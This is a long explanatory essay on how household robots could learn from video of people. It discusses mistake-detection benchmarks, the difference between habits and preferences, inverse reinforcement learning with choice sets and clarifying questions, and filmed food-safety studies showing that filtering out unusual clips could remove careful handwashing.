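The newest detectors take written instructions as input. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) gave a video and a numbered list of steps to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. With no training on the task, the model divided the video into steps, flagged apparent mistakes and explained them. On EgoPER it scored 41.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged errors that are real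 with the share of real errors that get flagged. The best specially trained detector scored 39.0. On *CaptainCook4D*, which used a different measure, the model scored slightly lower than the trained detectors, 69.0 to 72.3.

A plain list of steps worked at least as well as a full task graph, and spelling out the dependencies between steps tended to cause errors. When the model misidentified an early step, the dependencies spread the error to later ones. This method is attractive for households because adapting it to a new recipe only requires typing a new list.

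### How many errors they catch

In a study published in November 2026, Feldman and colleagues wanted to warn cooks of errors in time to fix them. Their software works online, meaning that it analyses video as it arrives, without access to later footage. It starts with five seconds of video, sampled at one frame per second, along with the recipe and up to 12 of its earlier results. If the person hasn't finished an action, the software adds another five seconds and repeats the analysis. Once an action is complete, it reports which step the person attempted, when it began and ended, and whether it was correct, a modification, a slip, a correction or an addition. At the end, it lists any steps it didn't detect as omissions.

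The table shows F1 scores for two designs built on the same vision-language model, tested on 58 EgoPER videos, 25 of which contained errors. The first design chained three separately trained copies of the model, one to identify the step, one to find its start and end, and one to judge how well the person did it. The second made all three decisions at once.

| | Chain of three models | One joint model |
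|---|---|---|
| Errors and correct steps, averaged | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| Modifications | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Additions | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| Slips | 37.5% | 56.4% |
| Corrections (only five examples) | 53.3% | 40.0% |

The chain did worse on slips partly because an early error affected the later judgements. If the first model picked the wrong step, the last model compared the person's action with the wrong instruction.

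The headline scores are impressive, but 84.1% and 41.0 aren't comparable because Feldman and colleagues calculated theirs differently from Ozsoy and colleagues. Training on labelled examples greatly improved the vision-language model, which had scored 8.9% beforehand. But those examples came from the same five recipes as the test, and nobody has shown that the trained model would recognise mistakes in other chores, such as loading a dishwasher.

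Tests on longer and more varied recordings give much lower figures. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a popular older test was nearly meaningless. The older test cut each video off at the first error and gave credit for marking the last step as wrong, so a program that never looked at the video could get a perfect score by always reporting two steps and calling the second one an error.

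Wen and colleagues scored complete recordings and limited each detector to one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work. Their detector keeps separate records of what the person has done and how much of the task has been completed correctly, so an error goes into the first record without advancing the second. The detector caught 15.4% of the errors in *CaptainCook4D*, compared with 12.8% for the next best. In HoloAssist, a dataset of mostly assembly tasks with unplanned errors, it caught 3.4%.

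A company that only wants to clean up its training data could do better than this. It has the whole recording, so the software can look ahead, and false alarms do little harm. At one false alarm per ten minutes, the software would raise about 600,000 in the 100,000 hours of video NVIDIA has released. Cutting 30 seconds for each would remove 5,000 hours, or 5% of the collection. Missing 85% of the errors would be the bigger problem, but the company could catch more of them by accepting more false alarms.

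General-purpose models did badly on *EgoErrorVQA*, a benchmark that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) published in August. It has 5,417 questions about 31 tasks, based on clips from four datasets, including *CaptainCook4D*. In the multiple-choice part, the model gets the procedure, a clip, the name of the action and definitions of eight error types, such as wrong object, wrong order, omission and equipment failure. It must identify whether the person made an error and, if so, which type. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the models, 20.8%, while people scored 73.1%. On the open-ended questions, the best model averaged 3.33 out of 5 and people averaged 3.77.

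No model identified more than 29% of the omissions. The highest accuracy was 66.4%, but about 71% of the clips contained no error, so always answering "correct" would have beaten every model. Li and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025 and showed them at most 32 frames per clip, so the best current models may well do much better. People missed about a third of the errors even when they knew which action to check, so human annotators would also leave many errors in the data.

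### Adding realistic errors to clean recordings

Error detectors need examples of errors, and natural ones are hard to collect. In April 2026, Loginova and Keller introduced PIE-V, which adds five types of invented error to recordings of people doing a task correctly. The table shows the probability of each type when PIE-V puts an error in the first, middle or last third of a task. The thirds are equal in effort, judged by how long the steps take and how complicated their descriptions are.

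| Type | Kitchen example | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong execution | Spilling the milk | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Deletion | Not turning off the hob | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Substitution | Taking a pepper instead of a cucumber | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Insertion | Salting the eggs a second time | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Transposition | Whisking before adding the milk | 10% | 20% | 10% |

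PIE-V draws on psychology to decide where to place errors. People fumble at the start because the task is unfamiliar and again at the end because they are tired. They get steps out of order when they have the most to keep in mind, and forget steps near the end, when their attention drops. PIE-V also places more errors in the middle overall, at a relative rate of 0.19 compared with 0.10 at the start and 0.14 at the end, so forgotten steps are about as common in the middle as at the end.

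PIE-V then simulates whether the person notices the error. They are more likely to notice a serious error in an essential step, and less likely when the step is demanding. A person who notices may still do nothing, but if they act, PIE-V sets how many steps later they correct the error and how, for example by redoing the step or undoing an extra one. In one example, a simulated person repairing a bicycle fits a wheel wrongly into the fork, stops, and refits it before tightening the nuts.

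A language model rewrites the list of steps to match, and it must keep later steps consistent with each change. If the cook takes a pepper from the fridge, they must later wash and chop a pepper. A second model checks that the new sequence is possible, and video generators produce replacement clips. Loginova and Keller applied this method to 50 recordings of 17 tasks, adding 102 errors and 27 corrections.

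PIE-V sets its error probabilities by hand, drawing on theories such as Reason's and Norman's, rather than measuring them in kitchens. It can therefore be used to test whether a detector finds the errors psychologists would expect, but not to learn how often people forget to turn off the hob. A robot would need that frequency to infer from a hot pan what its owner wanted.

### Errors and harmless variations

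Loginova and Keller devised a test for whether a departure from a recipe matters. An annotator compares a correct performance with one that contains a marked departure, and imagines that the person never repairs it. The departure counts as an error if it would plausibly change the intended outcome, make a later step impossible, or leave something in the wrong state along the way. Otherwise it is a harmless variation. Stirring tea with a knife would normally be harmless, but forgetting the water would be an error.

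Five annotators applied the test to 25 videos from each of four existing datasets. They judged 74% of the labelled errors in CaptainCook4D to be real, but only 51% of those in EgoPER. The figure was 89% for the best version of PIE-V, although annotators rated its errors slightly less natural than those in CaptainCook4D (3.41 against 3.71 on a five-point scale).

The result for EgoPER casts doubt on detectors' high scores on that dataset. The joint model of Feldman and colleagues did best on modifications, which made up 33 of the 73 errors in its test. By definition, modifications need not change the outcome. The model did much worse on slips, which always need repair. A robot company that used it as a filter might discard many harmless clips of people stirring with a knife and keep many of the misplaced pours.

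To apply the test, the annotator has to know the intended outcome. For example, an annotator can count the man's unwashed hands as an error only if they know that the melon has to be safe to eat.

### When nobody has written a recipe

*EgoOops* (2024), another dataset, defines mistakes as "deviations from instructional steps", and Peddi and colleagues use nearly the same definition. The instructions supply the objective before the software processes any video. This is a legitimate way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but these detectors check whether people followed instructions rather than infer what they wanted.

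The difference between an error and a modification matters in someone's own kitchen, but hardly matters when a company hires people to follow a recipe. Feldman and colleagues give sweetening tea with sugar instead of honey as an example of a modification. A woman who does this at home probably likes sugar, and a robot that learned to use honey instead would be learning the recipe writer's taste.

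It is unclear whether any robot developer uses these detectors to filter its training video. Researchers mostly present them as parts of an assistant that warns people or checks finished work. To filter unscripted footage this way, a developer would first need a procedure for each recording, and could ask a language model to write one. This might work well for the pan, since almost any sensible procedure for cooking eggs ends with turning off the heat.

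But the model would have to guess from the video what the person was making, and an error can change the guess. Someone who forgets the cheese in a cheese omelette appears to have made a plain omelette correctly. Cups put in the wrong cupboard would be even harder to detect, because no general procedure for clearing up specifies which cupboard they go in.

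## How can a robot tell a habit or an oversight from a preference?

When a robot sees the man in the rented flat put cups to the left of the sink, it has to work out whether he wants them there or is acting from habit. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, mostly with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a toxin, and returns the rat to the lever. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less. If it presses as much as before, psychologists conclude that the lever itself triggers the pressing and call the pressing a habit.

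This test is called outcome devaluation. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that food is withheld during the test so that the animal can't learn afresh what pressing leads to.

### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) ran a version of the test in a campus cinema. They gave 98 people a box of popcorn to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers. The popcorn was either an hour old or seven days old. Another 60 people got the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale.

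| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but in the cinema they still ate about 63% of the box, whether it was fresh or stale. The 10-point difference in the table was too small for the study to distinguish from zero, though that doesn't prove there was no difference. In the meeting room, people with strong habits left much more of the stale popcorn. In a second experiment, people ate in the cinema with their non-dominant hand, and freshness again affected how much the habitual eaters ate.

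A habit therefore tends to persist when its outcome gets worse but not when the surroundings change. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reviews work from his own laboratory and also concludes that habits depend more on context than goal-directed actions do.

The result with the non-dominant hand suggests that teleoperation could help separate habits from preferences. Someone steering a gripper is doing a familiar chore in an unfamiliar way, so they may rely less on routine and more on what they want. A company could record the same person clearing up by hand and by remote control, then look for choices that differ. It would have to ignore differences caused by clumsy control, but clumsiness is unlikely to explain why someone chose a different cupboard.

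### Why the test is hard to run on people

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in human volunteers. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a second standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and didn't detect habits in people either.

In some studies, by contrast, most volunteers seemed to act habitually after a single day of training. They had learned to press keys for two snacks, then eaten one until they were sick of it, and many kept pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they could sensibly earn some for later even when full.

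Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the volunteers money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly pressed the key for that outcome less. The other 36 changed less, and they also rated the losing outcome as more attractive than the 71 did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. Three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one.

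A household robot could make the same error as the snack studies. Suppose the left-hand cupboard starts to smell damp and the man keeps putting cups in it. This suggests a habit only if the smell bothers him, and the robot would need separate evidence that it does.

Psychologists also disagree about what a habit is. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips and concluded that habitual responses start regardless of a person's goals, although they can also work alongside those goals. A reply, *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, argues that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily and that a finer analysis of the same data supports one. A robot can leave part of this dispute aside, because it needs to know whether the man wants the cups to stay where he put them, whatever made him put them there.

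People usually want to do what they do out of habit. They form habits by repeating actions that got them what they wanted, so a habit is fairly good evidence of what someone wanted when they formed it. *Do habits always override intentions?*, a study of snacking, found that habits don't necessarily override intentions. It suggests that earlier studies that seemed to show otherwise may have been flawed, because they measured habits and intentions that mostly agreed. A robot that ignored all habitual behaviour would discard a lot of good information.

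### Applying the test to the cups

There are two plausible explanations for the cups in the left-hand cupboard. The man may want to keep cups together, as most people do, but have a habit of reaching left. Or he may prefer cups to the left of the sink in any kitchen. The table shows what each explanation predicts in four kitchens.

| Kitchen | He wants cups kept together but has a habit | He prefers the left-hand cupboard |
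|---|---|---|
| His own, with the cups on the left | Left | Left |
| The rented flat, with a similar layout but the cups on the right | Usually left | Left |
| An unfamiliar layout, with the cupboards far from the sink and the cups on the right | Usually right | Left |
| His own, after he complains that the left-hand cupboard is damp | Left, until he notices | Right |

Filming him in more flats like the rented one wouldn't help, because he would act the same way there under either explanation. The robot needs to see him in a kitchen that doesn't trigger the habit, or in one where the usual place has become a bad choice.

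Suppose a habit leads the demonstrator to put a cup on the left 90% of the time in a familiar layout and 10% of the time in an unfamiliar one, while a preference leads him to put it on the left 90% of the time in both. If the robot starts with even odds and sees him put one cup on the right in an unfamiliar layout, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of habit. Seeing him put ten cups on the left in familiar layouts would instead leave the odds even. The calculation assumes that habits weaken in unfamiliar layouts and preferences don't. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires an outside assumption of this kind, and this one at least comes from experiments.

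Families won't rebuild their kitchens for a robot, but kitchens change anyway when people move house, replace the bin, or start keeping baby food in a cupboard. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people who had moved seemed freer to act on their goals, so recordings from the first weeks in a new home could be unusually informative. Companies that record in rented flats could vary the layouts deliberately.

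### Choosing which environment to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a procedure for choosing the environment in which to request the next demonstration. The choice matters because demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, and demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can determine parts of the reward function that a single environment leaves ambiguous.

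1. The software first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn and makes a rough estimate of the reward.
2. For every environment, it then calculates how much another demonstration there would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. It requests a demonstration where the gain would be largest, updates the estimate and repeats the calculation.

One test used sets of 100 small simulated mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first step learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that the other squares were all worth the same. The equivalent in a kitchen would be locking the cup cupboard to see whether the man has a second choice.

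The method assumes that the expert has the same reward function in every environment and pursues it almost optimally, with a known amount of randomness. An appendix relaxes this and allows the expert to act on a slightly wrong version of the reward. Leaving out constants, and considering only the environments available for demonstrations, the result is

robot's shortfall ≤ estimation error + demonstrator's own shortfall

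More demonstrations reduce the estimation error, roughly in proportion to their number, but they don't reduce the demonstrator's own shortfall. A robot that watches someone with a mistaken objective therefore learns the mistake too.

Even this version assumes that one reward function explains what the demonstrator does everywhere. That may not be true of the man with the cups, who acts on habit in some kitchens and on preference in others. If all the available kitchens resemble his own, the method would infer that he values the left-hand cupboard. A designer could add a habit to the list of unknowns and have the software look for kitchens where habit and preference lead to different actions, such as the third one in the table. The published experiments used only small simulated worlds and experts without habits, so nobody yet knows how well this would work.

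### Allowing for what a person could do

Sometimes a person acts oddly because they have no better option. Two experiments suggest that very young children take this into account. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail because a hand slipped off the end. The children had never seen the toy come apart, but they pulled it apart about as often as children who had watched an adult succeed. In a second experiment, 60% of children pulled the toy apart after watching a person fail, compared with 10% after watching a mechanical device make the same movements.

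In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around her shoulders, only 21% did, and the rest used their hands. The researchers concluded that the infants took the blanket as the reason for the odd method. They also concluded that when her hands were free, the infants assumed she had some other reason, which made the method seem worth copying.

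Other researchers have offered simpler explanations. Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman found in 2002 that toddlers also produced Meltzoff's target actions after seeing the relevant parts of the objects close together, without seeing anyone try and fail. Markus Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy the forehead movement when they can match it to a movement of their own. The adult with free hands rested them on the table, as infants have to do when they lean forward. Miriam Beisert and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the blanket simply distracted the infants.

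It is therefore unclear how much infants reason about other people's constraints, but a robot can be designed to do so. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, call the demonstrations that a person is able to give their choice set. They use the Boltzmann model but compare each demonstration only with others in that set:

P(demonstration) = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the choice set

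In the paper's main example, a person uses a joystick to carry a cup of coffee with a robot arm, and spills at least 75% of it however hard they try. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions, the share of coffee kept in the cup and the share spilled, with β = 4. If it assumes the person could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, a demonstration that spills 75% favours a wish to spill by about 7 to 1. If it assumes they could only have spilled 75% or 100%, the same demonstration favours a wish to keep the coffee in the cup by about 2.7 to 1. After three such demonstrations, the odds are about 400 to 1 for a wish to spill under the first assumption and 20 to 1 against it under the second.

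A designer will rarely know the true choice set, so it matters whether the robot overestimates or underestimates what people can do. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates may become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates learns nothing. The proofs assume that people always pick the best option in their choice set. Under that assumption, they support underestimating, since a robot that has learned nothing can still ask what the person wants.

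The robot can't rely on demonstrations to show everything a person could do, because someone who is trying to teach it will avoid performing badly. If a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's software therefore generates alternatives by altering the recorded movement as if the person had been shakier, had given fewer commands, or had held the joystick in one position for longer. Whatever the real demonstration does better than these alternatives is probably something the person was trying to do.

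Ten students tested the method with a real robot arm. They used it to carry coffee, stack a marker and drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, with controls that the researchers had made awkward. For example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than either a method that assumed people could make any movement or one that compared demonstrations only with shaky versions of themselves. The researchers had set both the goals and the handicaps, so the study doesn't show whether a robot can recognise a handicap that nobody has specified in advance.

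Choice sets suit teleoperation. If a gripper has to stay dry, the operator's failure to wash it is no evidence about their hygiene standards, because washing wasn't an option. But choice sets don't help with habits. The man could easily have opened the right-hand cupboard, and shakier versions of his movement would miss the left-hand one more often. The software would correctly conclude that he was aiming for the left-hand cupboard, but he may have done so out of habit rather than preference.

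### Asking about whatever varies

A robot can also ask the person, but questions interrupt people, so it has to choose them carefully. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for doing this, called ASQ. In the paper's example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

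The Boltzmann model usually has one β for the whole task. ASQ has a separate one for each feature, such as the tilt of the cup or its distance from the laptop:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is the value of a feature in the demonstration, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how reliably they attended to it. The behaviour depends only on β multiplied by θ, so someone who cares a lot but pays little attention (θ = 2, β = 0.1) behaves exactly like someone who cares little but pays close attention (θ = 0.1, β = 2). The robot can't tell these two people apart by watching more demonstrations of the same kind.

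ASQ looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide what counts as a lot, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. Suppose the distance from the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 5 cm when people attend to it and 15 cm when they don't. A standard deviation of 9 cm across ten real demonstrations would then be about 22 times more likely if the demonstrators ignored the distance than if they attended to it, assuming the distances follow a bell curve.

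A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance from an apple. This avoids pointless questions, but it could also remove a feature that only one household cares about.

The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the laptop and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from both sets of demonstrations, it gives the laptop a low β in the original ones and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. In simulation, ASQ usually recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

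Merker and colleagues also studied the question with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. The robot started from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or a nearby person. The table shows how three new demonstrations changed its performance, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst movements available.

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change |
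|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |

The improvement was small and depended on the reweighting. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, performance after a named question fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Much of the benefit of asking may therefore come from identifying which feature the person is attending to, which the robot would otherwise have to guess.

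People who were asked the question mostly reported concentrating on the feature it named, whereas those who had watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what was wrong with it. But people interpreted the question in different ways. Some kept the cup as far from the laptop as possible, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. Five of the 12 preferred the question, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

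The study made the robot's job easier in two ways. The question always named the right feature, so the results don't show the effect of errors in detecting neglect. The researchers also told participants all four goals at the start and reminded them before each condition, so everyone knew that the robot should stay away from the laptop. This design is reasonable for testing whether questions direct attention, but it leaves out people who don't care about the feature. At home, someone who has never worried about the laptop might keep the robot well away from it only because of the question, and the robot would infer a preference that the question had created. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

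### Why a steady habit raises no question

ASQ is well suited to oversights because they happen only some of the time. If a woman uses a coaster on some mornings and not on others, the variation should prompt a question.

It is badly suited to habits. Suppose a man always reaches across the laptop by the same route, and his distance from it has a standard deviation of only 2 cm. With the same invented figures as before, attention now explains his behaviour about 10,000 times better than neglect does. The robot would infer that he is carefully controlling the distance and wants the cup close to the laptop, and it wouldn't ask him about this. The same would happen if the woman put her cup on the bare wood every morning.

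Low variation shows that something controls the action, but that could be a routine or a preference. To catch habits, a robot would need a further reason to ask. One reason might be that a consistent action, such as putting a wet cup on bare wood, seems likely to have a bad result. Another might be that the person keeps doing the same thing after something relevant has changed, as in the devaluation test. The language model in ASQ might help with the first, since it is already used to judge what typical people care about, but Merker and colleagues didn't design it to detect consistent behaviour that seems unwise.

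### Can people report their own habits?

A question only helps if the person can answer it, and people are poor at recognising when they act from habit. USC Today describes a study in which coffee drinkers said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. The researchers then recorded their tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week, and found that habit had as strong an influence as tiredness. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports this study and an experiment on helping, in which 809 people also tended to explain their behaviour by how they felt, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

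Questionnaires about habits have similar problems. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, Gardner and Tang (2013) asked 20 students to think aloud while filling in two common ones, and found problems in 10% of the responses. Some students weren't confident that they could tell whether they acted automatically, and some struggled to remember what they had done or what had prompted it.

The popcorn study suggests that a robot would do better to ask people how good an outcome is than why they acted as they did. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people in a pilot study why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good or gave a similar reason. That can't be the whole explanation for people who eat stale popcorn as readily as fresh. But in the main experiment, habitual eaters accurately reported that the stale popcorn was worse, even though this judgement had little effect on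 how much they ate.

A robot should therefore ask people what result they want rather than why they did something. If it asks, "Why did you put the cups on the left?", the man may make up an explanation, such as that they are easier to reach there. If it says, "The other cups are on the right. Where would you like these?", he only has to say what he wants. The woman with the wet cup may not know whether she ignores the coaster out of habit, but she can probably say whether she minds rings on the table.

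Whether to ask also depends on how often the robot will use the answer. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that she wants a coaster, an unwanted coaster would annoy her by 1 unit, and a question would annoy her by half a unit. For a single morning, the robot should use the coaster, because the expected annoyance is only 0.3 units. Over 100 mornings, that adds up to 30 units, so it should ask once and remember what she says.

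## What should a robot do with unsafe practices that most people share?

A woman can see the rings on her table and say whether she minds them, but she can't tell by looking at a slice of melon whether the cook had raw sausage on their fingers. When people can't see a danger, they can do something unsafe for years without noticing any harm. If most of them do it, comparing their recordings won't reveal the problem.

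### A filmed breakfast

In 2022, 251 people cooked a breakfast much like the one in the rented flat. Cates, Viator and colleagues filmed them for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in three identical test kitchens in North Carolina, with eight cameras in each (*Food Safety Consumer Research Project*, 2023). The participants made patties from raw pork sausage, cooked four eggs, and prepared a fruit salad with cantaloupe. They thought they were testing a new sausage and its packaging. The researchers had added harmless bacteria that glow green under ultraviolet light to the sausage, so they could check afterwards where the raw meat had spread.

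One group in the study got sausage with the separate safe handling label that US rules require, and the other got sausage with similar advice in the cooking instructions.

| What the researchers counted | Usual label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| People who tried to wash their hands before cooking | 55 of 125 (44%) | 53 of 126 (42%) |
| Occasions during cooking that called for a wash, and on which people tried to wash | 215 of 1,260 (17%) | 216 of 1,202 (18%) |
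| Attempts during cooking that were adequate | 9 of 215 (4%) | 3 of 216 (1%) |
| Attempts after cracking eggs that were adequate | 0 of 84 | 1 of 83 (1%) |
| Fruit salads with sausage bacteria on the melon | 33 of 125 (26%) | 30 of 126 (24%) |

The first row counts people and the second counts occasions. An occasion was any time someone touched raw sausage, cracked egg, unwashed melon, their phone or their own face and then touched something else, which happened about ten times per person. The 17% is therefore the share of occasions on which people washed their hands, not the share of people who did. A few careful people may have done most of the washing, or nearly everyone may have washed once or twice. A robot company would want to know which, because it would have careful cooks to learn from only in the first case.

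An adequate wash had to follow all the steps that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, including rubbing the hands with soap for at least 20 seconds. People met this strict standard on 12 of 2,462 occasions, or about 0.5%. Those who tried to wash during cooking rubbed for about ten seconds on average, but Cates and colleagues did not estimate how much good a ten-second wash does.

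Across both groups, a quarter of the fruit salads had bacteria from the sausage on the melon. People eat such foods raw, so no later cooking kills the bacteria (USDA, 2023). The sink was contaminated in 37% of cases.

The label made no measurable difference to handwashing. But both versions included an instruction to wash hands after touching raw meat, so the study can't show what people would have done without one. Most participants had the instruction in front of them and didn't follow it.

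Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason. In interviews afterwards, 74% of participants said they knew to wash a cantaloupe before cutting it, but only 25% had tried to. Even if everyone who tried to wash the melon knew the advice, about half of the participants knew it and didn't follow it. Some of them probably forgot, and others committed what Reason would call a routine violation.

The figures for washing before cooking are less certain, because a participant who opened a drawer to look for a pan and then washed counted as not having washed first, and a quarter of participants had used hand sanitiser on the way in. In earlier rounds of the research, before the pandemic, more than 70% of people tried to wash before they started. The rate during cooking was low in every round that measured it separately, though it depended on the food. It was 26% for people cooking chicken thighs and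 3% for people cooking frozen, breaded chicken that was raw inside. A robot that copied these participants would be less careful with raw chicken that doesn't look raw.

People may be even less careful at home. About half of the participants checked their sausages with a thermometer, but 44% of the thermometer owners who did so said they didn't usually use one for sausage patties at home. Being filmed, or just having a thermometer in the drawer, seems to have made them more careful. Someone who wears a head camera for months probably stops noticing it.

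### Why a majority filter makes things worse

Behaviour cloning would copy the participants' low rate of handwashing, and filtering the recordings first could lower it further.

Suppose a company has 100 clips of the moment after someone touches raw sausage. In 83 of them the person carries on cooking, and in 17 they wash for ten seconds. The company uses a filter that, like the one by Sojib and colleagues, is based on the assumption that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and scores each clip by its distance from the average. For simplicity, suppose the filter measures only washing time, which averages 1.7 seconds with a standard deviation of about 3.8. A clip without any washing is then 0.5 standard deviations from the average, and a clip with a ten-second wash is 2.2 away. A clip of a careful cook washing for the full 20 seconds would be 4.9 away, so the filter would rate it the most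 suspect in the collection.

If the company deletes the worst 20 clips, all 17 washes go. A policy cloned from the other 80 never washes.

Real filters combine many measurements, so a difference in any one of them may matter less. But a trip to the sink changes the camera image, the position of the arms and the length of the clip, so it would probably still stand out.

Comparing each recording with a trusted set doesn't necessarily help. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) tests several scores of this type, including one that marks down any demonstration whose overall movement differs from the trusted set's average. If annotators trust every recording in which a good-looking breakfast reaches the table, most recordings in the set will show people with unwashed hands. A model that scores outcomes from camera images can't distinguish the contaminated melons from the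 others either, since they look the same.

Trusting whoever takes the most trouble can also fail. Many people rinse raw chicken before cooking it, which looks conscientious, but the USDA advises against it. *Observational Study of the Impact of a Food Safety Intervention* (2022) filmed 300 people who said they washed poultry, and 61% of those who received no advice washed the chicken. A robot that chose the most thorough-looking demonstrations would learn this habit along with handwashing.

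The same study shows how hard it is to identify the dangerous step. After receiving three emails with USDA's advice, 93% of a second group left the chicken unwashed. But among people who had received no emails, those who didn't wash the chicken contaminated the salad lettuce slightly more often than those who did (31% compared with 26%). The researchers suspect that hands carried the bacteria to the lettuce. Contamination was lower in the group that received the emails (about 16% compared with 28%), perhaps because the messages made people more careful in general. Neither the most common practice nor the most laborious one is reliably the safest, and the researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which was safer.

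### Runny eggs

The US Food and Drug Administration advises people to cook eggs until the yolk is firm. In the breakfast study, 66 people described how they had fried their eggs, and only 13 (20%) had cooked the yolk hard. The other 53 left it at least slightly runny, because that was how they liked it.

A designer could ask whether the robot can remove the danger from a common practice and keep everything the person values. If it can, the unsafe practice is unlikely to be part of the person's objective. For example, eating runny yolks and preparing food with unwashed hands are both common, and both carry a risk of food poisoning. If the robot washes its gripper before cutting a melon, the person loses only a few seconds and the melon tastes the same, but if it cooks the yolk firm, the person doesn't get the runny yolk they wanted.

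With eggs, the robot may sometimes be able to preserve both safety and taste. Some shops sell eggs pasteurised in the shell, which would allow a runny yolk at much lower risk. If the household has only ordinary eggs, the robot has to give up some safety or some taste.

The preference for soft yolks is real, but it may not be fully informed. Of the 114 people who left any kind of egg soft, including scrambled eggs, 28% said they knew about the FDA's advice and 66% said they didn't. Some of the second group might choose firm yolks if they knew, and others would keep theirs soft. A robot can't tell which from their behaviour, because someone who has never heard of the risk fries an egg the same way as someone who has accepted it.

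The cook may also be choosing for other people. A quarter of the participants lived with someone at higher risk from food poisoning, such as a child aged five or under, a pregnant woman or a person over 60. If a father likes runny eggs, that doesn't mean he accepts the risk for his four-year-old.

### Whose standard should decide?

The strongest reason to let the user decide is that the user knows what the food is for, including how much they enjoy a runny yolk, which no public agency can judge. But the robot would have to learn the user's standard more from what they say than from what they do. In the breakfast study, 89% of people said they had washed their hands before cooking, about twice the share recorded on camera, and nearly all of them said they usually did so at home. These answers are poor evidence of how often people wash but better evidence of how they think a cook should behave,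 although some may just have wanted to make a good impression. Either way, few people told the interviewer that they saw no need to wash.

For handwashing, the user's stated standard and the public one mostly agree, and only the recorded behaviour conflicts with them. Most users would not object if a robot departed from their demonstrations by washing its gripper.

Public guidance rests on evidence that nobody can gather by looking round a kitchen. But agencies write it for whole populations, and following it exactly can be tiresome. At ten washes per breakfast and 20 seconds of rubbing per wash, a cook would spend more than three minutes rubbing their hands. The handwashing advice is also written for human hands, so someone would have to work out what counts as an adequate wash for a rubber-tipped gripper. A robot that applied the guidance without exceptions would serve firm yolks to the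 four in five people who didn't fry theirs that way. A family that found the robot fussy might turn off all its safety rules, including the important ones.

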